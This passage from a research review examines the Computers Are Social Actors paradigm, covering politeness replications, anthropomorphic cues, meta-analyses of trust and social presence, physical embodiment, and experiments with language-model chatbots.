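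Nass and Moon's argument also depends on the machines of their time. Gray and colleagues describe a Google engineer who argued in 2022 that the chatbot he was working with must be sentient. Google dismissed him, in part because others were not convinced. But he was an expert who had thought about the question and sincerely believed the chatbot was sentient, so researchers who study chatbots cannot assume, as Reeves and Nass did, that technical experience guards against such beliefs.

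### The programmer or the company

People readily treat two computers as separate parties, even when they assume the same person programmed both. This counts against the explanation that people are polite to a computer because they are thinking of its programmer. Nass and Moon ruled out "intentional social responses" more generally.

Researchers use the term "source orientation" for a person's sense of whom or what they are dealing with. After their programmer experiment, Sundar and Nass ran another that replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room. Again, people responded differently when they thought they were dealing with a human.

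The experiments are good evidence that people do not normally think of using a computer as talking with its programmer, but weaker evidence against the possibility that they vaguely assume somebody wrote the words. This is because participants who are told they are dealing with the programmers may start to wonder whether the programmers will read their answers, which is quite different from vaguely knowing that programs have authors.

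These tests also don't show whether people respond to the company behind a machine. The Stanford tutor had no brand, but an airline's chatbot represents the airline, and a passenger who swears at it after a cancelled flight is plausibly angry with the airline. The machine has also become harder to identify, since the same assistant may answer through a phone and a kitchen speaker while its program runs on a distant server. In the earlier voice studies, students treated a familiar voice as the same actor even when it came from a different computer, so people seem to direct their social responses at whatever appears to be speaking.

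### A wish to please the experimenter

Participants in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and behave accordingly. Reeves and Nass answered this objection by pointing out that nobody in the politeness study guessed that it was about politeness or that the number of computers mattered. Everyone thought it was about how people learn with computers.

This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because people who have guessed a study's purpose and want to help have a reason not to say so. The design gives better protection than the interviews. Someone who wanted to please the researchers by praising their software could do so on either computer, so a general wish to please would raise both groups' ratings equally and would not explain the gap between them. Caution about the computer that held their test scores might still explain it.

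Reeves and Nass took the influence of human staff seriously in other settings. They warned companies that people who get an interviewer's help with a product will want to be polite to the interviewer when judging it. The reciprocity experiment is less open to this objection, because someone eager to please the researchers could have worked hard on either computer.

### Scripts for machines

The explanations so far assume that people who respond socially to a machine are using rules they learned with other people. Gambino and colleagues dropped this assumption. By 2016 over 80 per cent of American households had a computer, up from under 40 per cent in 1997, and many people had dealt for years with machines that talk. Gambino and colleagues argued that such people have learned scripts specific to machines and apply them as mindlessly as human ones.

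For example, someone asking a friend to switch off the lights might say "Could you get the lights?" and then "Thanks". The original version of CASA predicts that someone who talks to a voice assistant without thinking will speak in much the same way, and would have to remember that it is a machine before saying "Lights off". Under the revision, a person who has used the assistant for years automatically follows a script for it. The user says its name, gives a short command, and repeats the command more slowly if nothing happens. So when an experienced user is tired or busy, the original version predicts more politeness and the revision predicts less. Both predict politeness from a newcomer, who has no machine script yet.

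Experienced users still treat the assistant as a partner that listens and answers, but they follow rules learned from earlier dealings with machines. So if a study doesn't find people using human manners with a machine, that doesn't necessarily mean they have stopped responding to machines as actors or started thinking harder about what machines are.

Gambino and colleagues support the revision with studies that followed people over time. Serholt and Barendregt (2016) found that children's social responses to robots decreased, apparently because the robots did not meet their expectations. Kim and Lim (2019) found that users did not trust a smartphone assistant at first but came to trust it over two months. These changes suggest that people learn from dealing with machines. They do not show that people store what they learn as a script and apply it without thinking, since children may also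 lose interest in a disappointing robot deliberately.

The revision also risks making the theory fit any result. If people treat a machine as they would treat a person, a researcher can say that they used a human script, and if they do not, that they used a machine script. To avoid this, researchers would have to describe the machine script before the experiment and show that people fall back on it when distracted. Gambino and colleagues recommend open-ended questions and long-term studies to find out what these scripts contain. They also suggest that people who are used to commanding machines may begin to treat other people like computers.

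### Does mindlessness fit language models?

Nass and Moon called social behaviour towards a computer mindless because people were following a social script that did not suit the machine. That is harder to say of a language model, because asking questions in full sentences, explaining the background and objecting to part of an answer are habits of human conversation that are also sensible ways to operate the program. Apologising to it for asking the same thing twice would be a better candidate for mindless behaviour.

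Liu's 2025 review, which Borges and Gill discuss, raises a related problem with applying older theories to chatbots. Psychologists use "parasocial" for one-sided bonds, such as a viewer's attachment to a television presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. Chatbots reply and adapt, so a person's bond with one is less one-sided than the word implies. But Liu warns that this responsiveness can lead researchers to describe the exchange as more reciprocal than it is.

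Borges and Gill still attribute social responses to mindlessness, but argue that it now takes more to trigger it. Heyselaar did not find politeness towards a desktop computer, which they interpret as a sign that a plain text box is no longer enough. In their view, an AI agent triggers the response when it has what they call identity markers, such as its own phone number, a lasting personality and a place in a group chat. The same language model can therefore feel like a tool in one program and like somebody in another.

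Their evidence comes from Liv, an agent that Borges built and added to his group chats for two months, and from twelve interviews with people who met it there. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photograph of her baby. Borges, who knew exactly how Liv worked, wrote, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." These cases are vivid, but they involve only one agent among its builder's friends, with no comparison group.

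Borges's remark also fits mindlessness badly. He kept reminding himself that Liv was a program, but the feeling persisted, as an optical illusion does. The old-brain argument allows for this more easily than Langer's idea of a lapse in attention.

The rising threshold and the machine scripts proposed by Gambino and colleagues are rival explanations of why people might stop being polite to a desktop computer. If the threshold has risen, a sufficiently personal agent should bring human manners back even in people who have used chatbots for years, whereas if those people have learned machine scripts, they should treat the new agent as they treat chatbots. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent, with and without its name, phone number and memory, to newcomers and long-standing chatbot users and following both groups for several months.

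## Which features of a machine bring out social responses?

Nass and his colleagues thought people would treat a machine as a social actor even if it had very few human features. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* they concluded that "minimal social cues" could make computer-literate people apply social rules to computers. A social cue is a feature that normally indicates a person, such as a voice, a face, a name or the use of language. In the personality experiment they changed only the computer's style of communication, and they argued from the results that a computer needs neither pictures nor artificial intelligence to have a personality.

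Several of the Stanford experiments used only plain text, which is good evidence that people can respond socially to a computer with few cues. The experiments do not show whether further cues would add anything, because the personality experiment had no richer computer for comparison. The researchers also did not explain which small cues would work, and one very small cue, a team name, had no effect on the students in the blue team. Nass and Moon later listed as an open question whether some features of a computer bring out stronger responses than others.

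### Primary and secondary cues

Lombard and Xu tried to answer that question with their "media are social actors" paradigm, which extends CASA from computers to any device that conveys information, including books and robots. They wanted to explain when people feel, knowingly or not, that the device itself is a social partner. Researchers usually call this feeling social presence.

In their account, a primary cue can create social presence by itself, although a machine can also create it without one. Primary cues include a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape. They argue that humans evolved to respond to these features, and point out that people see faces in the fronts of cars and that one-year-olds follow a robot's gaze. Secondary cues, such as size, language, movement and a machine-sounding voice, are not enough by themselves. In one experiment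 they cite, people let a short robot come closer than a tall one, but the difference faded over three weeks of repeated trials.

Their main prediction is that the quality of the cues matters more than the number, so a machine with a convincing face should bring out stronger responses than one with several secondary cues. An experiment could contradict this prediction, but not the claim about minimal cues.

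The politeness experiment fits the scheme badly, because its text version offered only language, a secondary cue. Lombard and Xu can still explain the result, because they also hold that a device's ability to respond to its user should be enough by itself to bring out social responses. But almost any interactive program has that ability, including many that people treat as tools. They also expect people to respond automatically to machines with many strong cues, and to need deliberate imagination when cues are sparse, as when a driver names a car. The Stanford students responded socially to a machine with sparse cues and denied having done so, which does not look like deliberate imagination.

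Lombard and Xu add that responses depend on the person and the setting. They expect weaker responses from people who see humans as the most significant of all beings, and from people who keep finding that a machine falls short of their unrealistic expectations. They expect stronger responses from children and people who want company. For the setting, they list the task, whether other people are present and the culture's attitude to robots in social roles, but mostly don't predict the effects of these factors. They also argue that a study showing that people treat machines differently from humans would not refute their view, since people also treat strangers differently from friends. That is reasonable, but it means researchers have to say beforehand which response they expect.

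### What the pooled experiments show

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give a better idea of how much cues matter. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) combined 800 effects from 142 papers on text chatbots, with 41,642 participants. The experimenters made some chatbots more humanlike than others and measured participants' attitudes, feelings, trust and behaviour.

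Klein found a pooled effect of g = 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44), where g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At that size, a person who used the more humanlike chatbot would respond more favourably than a person who used the plainer one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The benefit varied with the kind of response and the conditions. Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of how well health chatbots communicate and warned that few had examined effects on people's health.

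Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled experiments on social robots, a term they used to include chatbots and virtual characters. They analysed 25 studies of social presence (2,498 participants) and 44 studies of trust (4,147 participants). More humanlike cues correlated with social presence at 0.17 to 0.18 and with trust at 0.14 to 0.17. These would be effects of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on Klein's scale, so both sets of experiments show a real but small average effect.

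The table gives the correlations for each type of cue, with the number of studies in brackets. There are ranges because some papers reported only that a result was not significant. The lower figure includes those results as zero, and the higher figure excludes them.

| Cue | Social presence | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Face and gaze | 0.69 (1) | 0.17 to 0.28 (6) |
| Movement | 0.24 to 0.30 (4) | 0.20 to 0.31 (8) |
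| Voice | 0.16 (7) | 0.13 (8) |
| Language style | 0.12 (5) | 0.22 (7) |
| Appearance | 0.07 to 0.08 (4) | 0.10 to 0.12 (13) |

Xu and colleagues concluded that these figures support the idea that the quality of a cue matters. But appearance comes last in both columns, even though a humanlike shape is one of Lombard and Xu's primary cues. Language, a secondary cue, had a significantly larger effect on trust than appearance did.

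The evidence for the features at the top of the table is also weaker than it looks. The 0.69 for faces comes from one experiment in which 24 people worked with a robot that either did or did not seem to look at things. The same 2020 paper, by Terzioğlu and colleagues, provided three of the four results on movement and social presence. The fourth, from a study with 110 participants, showed almost no difference between gestures and other movements. Until other laboratories repeat the work on gaze, it is safer to call movement and faces promising than to rank them first.

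The low figure for appearance averages conflicting results. In one study, 35 people felt much more social presence with a humanlike robot than with an animal-like one. In another, 48 people felt less social presence with a stick figure on the screen than with plain text. So appearance can matter a good deal, but making it more humanlike does not reliably increase social presence.

For social presence, about 86 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Xu and colleagues found that none of the factors they tested explained this variation: participants' age and gender, the year of publication, whether people interacted with the robot, and whether it was in the room. The results for trust were more consistent. Cues had larger effects on trust when the robot was physically present and in samples with more women, and smaller effects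 among university students. The student result is evidence against a possible criticism of the Stanford samples, that students are unusually responsive.

Two more facts suggest caution about the size of the effects. The average correlation for social presence was 0.27 to 0.29 when all studies counted equally but 0.17 to 0.18 when larger studies counted for more, so small studies were reporting larger effects. Xu and colleagues also left out five papers that measured behaviour, such as how people shared resources. Their figures therefore describe questionnaire answers about robots, whereas the strongest Stanford evidence came from behaviour.

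### What a physical body adds

A robot on a video screen has a body but is not in the room. Li separated these two features in *The benefit of being physically present* (2015), a survey of 33 experiments. People found robots more persuasive and judged them more positively in the room than on a screen. These responses seemed to depend on the robot's physical presence rather than on its having a body.

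*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* shows how researchers can isolate the effect of physical presence. One hundred people, assigned to five groups, solved a series of puzzles. One group got no advice, and the other four occasionally got advice from a robot tutor on how to play. For one of these four, the researchers chose the advice at random, to test whether any remark from a robot would help. The other three got advice suited to their own play. One heard only the robot's voice, one saw the robot on video, and one sat with the robot itself.

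People who had the robot in the room solved most of the puzzles faster on average, and improved more than any other group when they solved the same puzzle again. The voice and video groups also got personalised advice, so the advice alone cannot explain the difference. With about 20 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Faster learning is also not itself a social response, and people may have paid more attention to the robot because it was moving beside them.

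Bainbridge, Hart and Kim (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, measured behaviour that is more clearly social. People moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. They greeted it and cooperated with it in both conditions, but they were more likely to follow its odd request to put books in a rubbish bin when it was in the room. They also gave the physically present robot more personal space. Caution around a moving machine may explain some of that distance, but it doesn't explain why people followed the request to throw books away.

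Touch may be part of what a robot's presence adds. Xu and colleagues list small experiments in which people felt more social presence when they could touch a virtual character's shoulder or when a toy-like robot had warm skin. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which a physical body increased social presence when people could touch the robot, but had no effect or a negative one when they could not.

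A body can also make a machine feel less social. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) describes an assistant that was first tested online and then put in a physical robot, which guided people through a task with wires and a lamp. People found the two versions about equally helpful, but average social presence was 5.55 online and 4.09 with the robot, and ratings of trust and competence fell from 5.74 to 4.87. This isn't a clean test of embodiment, because people with the robot also had to handle wires and remember spoken instructions, which could make any partner seem less social.

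### Experiments with language models

Older chatbots could follow only a few scripts, so researchers had to add human features one at a time. A language model already converses fluently, so it is unclear what a name or a warmer manner still adds. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, then asked them what had made it seem human or not.

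People mostly mentioned the conversation: how well it flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, but when asked directly in a questionnaire, 75 per cent rated the chatbot as conscious. This suggests that many people had not thought about it until they were asked, so such ratings are weak evidence of what they believe.

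In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers varied two sets of a chatbot's features. The first set, presentation, included a human name such as Alex, a human emoji instead of a robot one, informal language and a variable reply speed. The second, sociability, meant warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. On a five-point scale, the first set made the chatbot seem more humanlike by 0.20 points and the second by 0.18. Together they added 0.39, about the sum of the two. This supports Lombard and Xu's secondary prediction, that the number of cues also matters.

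People did not trust the more humanlike chatbots more. In a game played for real rewards, they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and those with the most humanlike version entrusted practically the same amount as those with the least humanlike one. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect. However, people with the humanlike version wrote more. The researchers suggest that trust depends on whether a system seems competent and shares the user's goals, which the humanlike cues did not affect.

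Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, seem to disagree with Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. Across more than 2,000 interactions, models that people found warm and understanding also seemed more humanlike and more trustworthy to them. Competence predicted trust but not how humanlike a model seemed. The two studies are compatible if people who like a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth experimentally, so their result is better evidence of the effects of warmth, at least in short chats about food.

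Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, tested a package of cues on 536 people in China. Each person watched a video in which an AI presenter gave advice about sleep. People who saw a more realistic presenter, who gestured more and spoke more personally, reported more social presence. Every video was labelled as AI-generated, which shows that disclosure does not cancel the effect of the cues, but the experiment could not measure the effect of the label itself.

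The effect on trust is less certain. The researchers found no direct effect of the package on trust in the health information, but the data fitted an indirect route in which social presence made the presenter seem more credible, which in turn made the advice seem more trustworthy. However, they measured social presence, credibility and trust in one questionnaire, so someone who enjoyed the video might have scored high on each. The two versions also differed in length, and the researchers could not tell from this design which feature of the package made the difference.

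In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) tested whether people perceive a personality in a conversational agent and respond to it. Their model combines three human traits (extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness) with humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. In three experiments with 395 people in total, they gave agents different personalities, using a mock-up and two working systems built on language models. The personalities affected how satisfied users were, whether they wanted to keep using the agent and how strongly they felt its social presence.

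The Stanford finding that a computer's manner matters still holds with language models. There is less support for the assumption that people see human personality traits in machines. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from people to machines, but extraversion did not appear as a separate trait, and a standard human personality questionnaire gave unreliable results. The Stanford researchers had built extroverted and introverted computers by changing the pitch, speed and volume of a voice. People may well respond to such differences without sorting machines into the types they use for people.

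### When human likeness backfires

The best-known case is the uncanny valley, a term from the roboticist Masahiro Mori. He suggested that people warm to machines as they become more humanlike, but feel revulsion when a machine is almost but not quite human. Lombard and Xu count this eeriness as a sign of strong social presence, since an ordinary machine would not be eerie. That is reasonable, but it means that neither warmth nor disgust can count against their claim that a humanlike shape is a primary cue. The uncanny valley may matter less for chatbots, since earlier studies cited in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) found weaker effects in agents that use only text or voice.

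Adding a cue can help or hurt, depending on the rest of the design. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people disclosed less private information when a humanlike face had a machine voice or a machinelike face had a human voice. A machinelike face with a matching voice earned more trust. Borges and Gill cite work by Seeger and colleagues in which features such as typing indicators and delayed replies on their own made a chatbot seem less human, but made it seem more human when combined with a human name or conversational language.

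The same design can also please one group and put off another. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, Brazilian participants said they trusted a more humanlike chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. When the chatbot had a human name and informal style but no extra warmth, Japanese participants trusted it less, were less willing to use it again and saw it less as a friend. The researchers suggest that people familiar with humanlike machines may be quicker to notice inauthenticity. About 100 people in each country tried each version, so these national differences need to be replicated before anyone relies on that explanation.

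### Names and personas

Borges and Gill propose that an agent's place in a user's social life matters more than how it looks or sounds in the chat window. They list six identity markers: a name, a picture, an entry in the user's contacts, a personality, membership of shared conversations, and persistence from one conversation to the next. They argue that together these markers lead users to see an entity rather than a tool, regardless of how capable the model is. Unlike the work of Huo and colleagues and Dregger and colleagues, this proposal has not yet been tested in a controlled experiment.

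A machine's name may affect how people respond to it. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt gave one robot a German name and another a Turkish one, and people judged a robot more favourably if its name suggested their own nationality. A name that refers to a real social group can therefore have an effect that the label "blue computer" did not. The evidence that any human name will help is weaker. Borges and Gill say a 2018 experiment by Araujo showed that a chatbot called Jamie, which also used informal language, increased social presence. But Xu and colleagues' table records a correlation of only about 0.08 for that experiment, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 175 people.

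Liv, the agent that Borges built, is also weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. Liv once telephoned a restaurant, corrected an employee who had misheard the name and booked a table. Someone who watched this might think of Liv as somebody because of what it could do, regardless of its name or phone number. Borges and Gill also describe thousands of users mourning GPT-4o's personality when the model was withdrawn, although it was a generic model that most people used in an ordinary chat window. A place in someone's contacts or group chats may strengthen such attachments, but people can evidently form them without it.

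## Do the original results still hold?

Reeves and Nass did not expect age or experience to weaken people's social responses to computers, because they thought these responses came from a brain that evolved long before computers existed. Over the next thirty years, researchers looked for such responses to phones, robots and voice assistants, but according to Heyselaar, nobody had repeated the original politeness experiment without changes.

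### The politeness experiment, thirty years on

Heyselaar did so in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the scripts and materials in the appendices of the original studies. The 132 participants averaged just under 23 years old, and three-quarters were women. Each sat alone in a cubicle at a desktop computer and went through the same tutorial, test and scoring as the Stanford students. Then 74 rated the tutor on the computer they had been using, and 58 went next door and rated it on an identical machine. Heyselaar left out the original study's third group, who had answered on paper, because a difference between paper and screen might come from the medium alone.

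Both groups rated the tutor 5.7 out of 10 on average, whereas the Stanford averages were 5.6 and 4.5. Heyselaar reran the analysis with groups of equal size and reached the same conclusion.

The replication also lacked the second sign of politeness, which is more uniform ratings on the tutoring computer. At Stanford, the spread of ratings was 2.0 on the tutoring computer and 2.5 on the other one. In the replication, it was 2.2 and 2.1. The original researchers compared the spreads adjective by adjective, whereas Heyselaar's reported degrees of freedom imply a less sensitive test that ignored the pairing. That hardly matters here, because the very slight difference was in the opposite direction from the one politeness would produce.

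### What 20 people can show, and what 132 can

Researchers compare effects across studies using *d*, which, like Klein's *g* for chatbots, gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With two equal groups of *n* people, *d* is the *t* statistic multiplied by the square root of 2/*n*. For the original experiment that is 3.5 × √(2/10), or about 1.6, which is very large for the effect of changing screens. At that size, the average student who stayed at the tutoring computer gave a kinder rating than about 94 per cent of those who moved.

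The table shows how often each study would find a statistically significant difference if the true effect had a given size.

| True effect (*d*) | Original (10 and 10 people) | Replication (74 and 58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 40% | over 99% |

A study as small as the original would miss a medium effect more than four times in five, and would exaggerate the effect when it did detect it. So we can learn little about the size of the effect from the original data, which are compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 2.6.

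The replication gave a *d* of -0.03, with a standard error of about 0.18. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly -0.4 to +0.3, which excludes even the lowest values consistent with the Stanford data but does not exclude a small effect. If the true effect of politeness to a desktop were 0.2, a replication of this size would miss it four times in five, and a researcher would need nearly 800 people for a good chance of detecting it. Even an effect of 0.36, which Klein found for adding humanlike cues to chatbots, would have had only a slightly better than even chance of being detected. Heyselaar's title, which says that the CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers, is therefore a little too strong. But the result is strong evidence against the claim that everyone responds this way, whatever their experience.

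### Luck, networks and nationality

The simplest explanation is that the original study overestimated the effect. If the true effect were medium-sized, a study with ten people per group would get a result as strong as the published one only about one time in fifty. Such flukes do get published, since striking results are easier to publish than dull ones. But the Stanford group reported the same pattern in another 30 people using computers with voices, so they would have had to be lucky twice. Overestimation probably explains much of the gap between the studies, but it is less likely to explain all of it.

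Heyselaar suggests instead that participants may have been polite on both computers. People in 2022 often assume that every device is connected through the cloud, so they may have thought that the first computer had access to what they typed into the second. Both Dutch groups gave average ratings close to those of the polite Stanford group (5.6) and well above those of the frank one (4.5), which gives this explanation some support. But averages from different countries and decades are hard to compare reliably, and the Dutch students may just have liked the tutor more.

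A paper questionnaire would have helped to settle this, because people don't expect their answers on paper to reach the computer. Chiasson had used one in 2004, in a study where 33 Canadian university students took a computer tutorial about animals and then rated it, some on the same computer and the others on paper. The overall averages on a five-point scale were 3.70 on the computer and 3.65 on paper. That is a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, with a range of roughly -0.6 to +0.9, so the study rules out an effect as large as 1.6 but not a medium one. Shared data cannot explain why these students gave about the same ratings on the computer as on paper.

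The Canadian result also makes it less likely that something peculiar to Dutch students explains Heyselaar's. Her experiment did differ from the Stanford one. The facts about American teenagers concerned most of the Stanford students' own country, and Heyselaar could not obtain the model of computer that they had used. A more serious problem is that neither experiment had a human tutor. If Dutch students would also tell a person frankly what they thought of a lesson, then their frankness with a computer would follow the same social rule, and the replication would not be evidence against CASA. Heyselaar could have tested this by having a third group rate a human tutor face to face.

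### Did the novelty wear off?

Heyselaar favors novelty as the explanation. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, and a program that taught, marked and praised was new to them. In support, Heyselaar cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching but lost this advantage within three weeks. In another study, people found a chatbot less likeable and less believable with each conversation.

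Those studies show enthusiasm fading, but enthusiasm doesn't fully explain the Stanford result. Enthusiasm for a new kind of program would have raised the ratings on both computers, since both groups had used the same tutor. Novelty would produce a gap between them only if it made people treat the computer as someone whose feelings they should spare. That could happen if newcomers know only human manners, as Gambino and colleagues suggest, but then the effect would end because people learned other ways to treat computers, not because they got bored.

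Heyselaar also argues that earlier studies found social responses to new technology and none to familiar technology, but the studies fit this pattern only loosely. Heyselaar counts robots as new in 2016 but not in 2021, and includes a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones among those that found social responses, though smartphones were hardly new by then.

In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002), 25 people did seven tasks on a smartphone or one of four handheld computers. None of them had used a handheld computer before. They listed fewer things they liked, and more they disliked, when the device was present, which is the opposite of what politeness would predict. How well they had done on the tasks seemed to matter much more than whether the device was there. With 25 people spread over five devices, this is thin evidence, but it points away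 from the idea that people are polite to machines that are new to them.

One of the supposed failures on Heyselaar's list is closer to a mixed result. In *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?*, Pfeifer and Bickmore (2011) gave 25 people aged 55 to 68 a pedometer and an animated exercise counsellor to talk to each day on their home computers. At the end of each session, the counsellor asked 13 of them how many minutes they had walked the day before, and the other 12 saw the same question as plain text. People were more likely to start a session when they had walked more, much as someone might avoid a trainer after a lazy day. Over 40 days, this tendency grew stronger among those who reported to the character and nearly disappeared among those who reported in text.

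The novelty explanation predicts the fading in the text group but not the growth in the other group. Only the last question differed between the groups, so the result needs repeating with more people before anyone relies on it. Still, this is one of the few studies to follow the same people for weeks, and it suggests that social responses can strengthen over time as well as weaken.

Experience with computers does not straightforwardly weaken social responses either. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) describes an informal survey in which most computer users expected experienced people to be the least likely to treat computers as people. A 2004 study by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles had found the opposite. Experienced users tended to believe a computer's flattery, felt better for it and judged the computer's performance more favourably, while inexperienced users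 did not. Heyselaar lists this study as a failure to find the effect, although the effect was missing only in the inexperienced users. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles suggested that people who have used computers for years do so automatically, which makes them more likely to treat computers as they would treat people, without thinking.

Johnson and Gardner then tested 60 Australian students, who worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included a computer. Again, only the experienced users reacted to being in a team. They enjoyed the tasks more, but those with a computer teammate also thought less of its information and changed their answers less to match it. Johnson and Gardner counted this as support for the media equation, comparing it to the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a poor member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. But students in the Stanford teammate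 experiment had moved towards the computer's answers, and that also counted as support. The flattery result is better evidence because its direction was predictable in advance.

These findings may be compatible with Heyselaar's. An experienced user in 2004 knew files and menus well but had rarely used a program that could hold a conversation, so general computer experience and experience with conversational programs could have opposite effects. A test of the novelty explanation should therefore measure how much people have used chatbots and voice assistants, as well as how long they have used computers.

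*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports an effect in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but none in adults aged 18 to 29, which is in line with the Radboud result. The researchers think familiarity has probably made young people less sensitive to social cues from computers. But many people in their forties have used computers for longer than a 20-year-old has been alive. If familiarity is the cause, it must matter when in life people acquired it, or what computers were like at the time.

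Comparing age groups also cannot show whether a difference comes from generation or stage of life, since today's 25-year-olds might become more considerate towards machines as they get older. Familiarity also doesn't obviously explain why the effect is clearest between 43 and 51, because people over 51 met computers even later in life. Researchers should repeat the study with that age band fixed beforehand. If the age difference is real, Reeves and Nass were wrong to think that the response is the same at every age.

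### Praise, style and newer machines

People may respond socially to computers in other ways even if they aren't polite to desktops. In Chiasson's experiment, the adults who showed no politeness in the animal tutorial also played a guessing game in which the computer either praised their suggestions or just moved on to the next round. Those who received praise gave higher ratings overall (3.65 against 3.26) and thought better of the computer's feedback. The effect was statistically significant in Chiasson's main analysis but not in a second one that made fewer assumptions about the data, so the evidence for it is fairly weak. Unlike politeness, it could also occur without people treating the computer socially, since praise is pleasant whatever its source.

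Chiasson ran the same tasks with 39 children aged 10 to 12, expecting them to respond more strongly than adults. Praise made no significant difference. In the politeness task, the children's answers were no kinder overall on the computer than on paper, but they rated the computer itself 4.49 out of 5 when answering on its screen and 4.03 on paper. Politeness ought to affect that judgement most, so Chiasson's conclusion that there was little evidence of media equation effects in children may be too harsh. However, this was one significant result among many comparisons. The children's ratings were also high throughout, about half a point above the adults', which left little room for a social cue to raise them.

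Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* reports another null result, this one on personality. Students discussed the Desert Survival Problem by text with a partner whose scripted remarks were either assertive or deferential. Some believed the partner was a program, and others believed it was a student next door. Both groups noticed the difference in style, but only those who thought they were talking to a person responded to an assertive partner by giving more advice and commands themselves. The Stanford personality experiment's finding that people prefer a computer whose style matches theirs can still be true, because people may like or dislike a program's manner without feeling a need to stand up to it.

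For chatbots, the closest thing to a replication is *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026). It revisited a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen, which tested whether a chatbot should write in an informal, personal style and whether it mattered that people knew the brand behind it. The informal style still increased social presence, which in turn improved attitudes to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. Knowing the brand made no significant difference, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. Fading novelty could explain the smaller effects, but effects also usually shrink when researchers repeat a study that overestimated them by chance.

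Heyselaar expects people to stop responding socially to today's chatbots and robots, as they did with desktops, perhaps within a generation. Others use the same reasoning to argue that CASA still holds for now. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, the researchers expected people to treat language models socially because the technology is still emerging and its social cues are more advanced than a desktop computer's. If people respond to novelty, their social responses should fade as chatbots become ordinary, but if they respond to the cues, the responses should last as long as chatbots converse fluently. Only studies that follow the same users for months or years can tell which is right, and Pfeifer and Bickmore followed 25 people for only six weeks.

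Some recent support for CASA is weaker than it appears. Dregger and colleagues write that the paradigm's "core assumption remains valid", apart from possible limits such as desktop computers, and cite Xue and colleagues (2026) for this. According to *CASA in Action*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, Xue and colleagues used text mining and surveys to study AI fitness coaches in the home. They related features such as interactivity and humanness to users' trust, and trust to how actively people used the coach. The study used CASA as its framework, so it assumed from the start that people treat the coach as a social actor. Even if a survey shows that people who find a coach humanlike also trust it more, it cannot show that they are following a rule they normally apply to people, which Heyselaar's participants failed to do.

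## How do responses to machines compare with responses to people?

Most of the experiments so far had no human partner, so they could support only the weak reading of CASA. Testing the strong reading requires human and machine partners in the same experiment.

To compare responses to machines and people, a study needs a human and a machine partner that do the same things equally well, so that they differ only in what they are or what participants think they are. Otherwise, people might enjoy talking to a stranger more than to a chatbot because the stranger was funnier. Researchers can have a human follow the machine's script, or have a hidden operator control the robot, which is called a "Wizard of Oz" design. They can also use the same program for both partners and tell half the participants that it is a person.

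In one experiment, people gave an impromptu speech and then heard feedback from either a robot or a human. Both evaluators used the same script of praise and constructive criticism. The human rehearsed to match the robot's pace and liveliness, and the researchers also matched the two for height.

### 146 studies with matched partners

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) screened 11,456 records for *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* and found 162 experimental studies in which adults dealt one to one with a machine or a human. The machine and the human had the same role and task, were equally capable, and could differ only in voice and appearance. The meta-analysis combined 468 effects from 146 of these studies, which had a median of about 116 participants.

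An earlier meta-analysis pooled feelings, task scores and bodily reactions into a single measure of social influence. Zhou and colleagues sorted the responses into 23 types and, by analysing each separately, found that people treat machines like humans in some ways but not in others.

They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, as Klein did for chatbots. This is the difference between two averages, in standard deviations, multiplied by 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of participants. The multiplication corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. It reduces the result by about 4 per cent with 20 people and by less than 1 per cent with 116. A negative *g* means that people showed less of the measured response to the machine than to a person.

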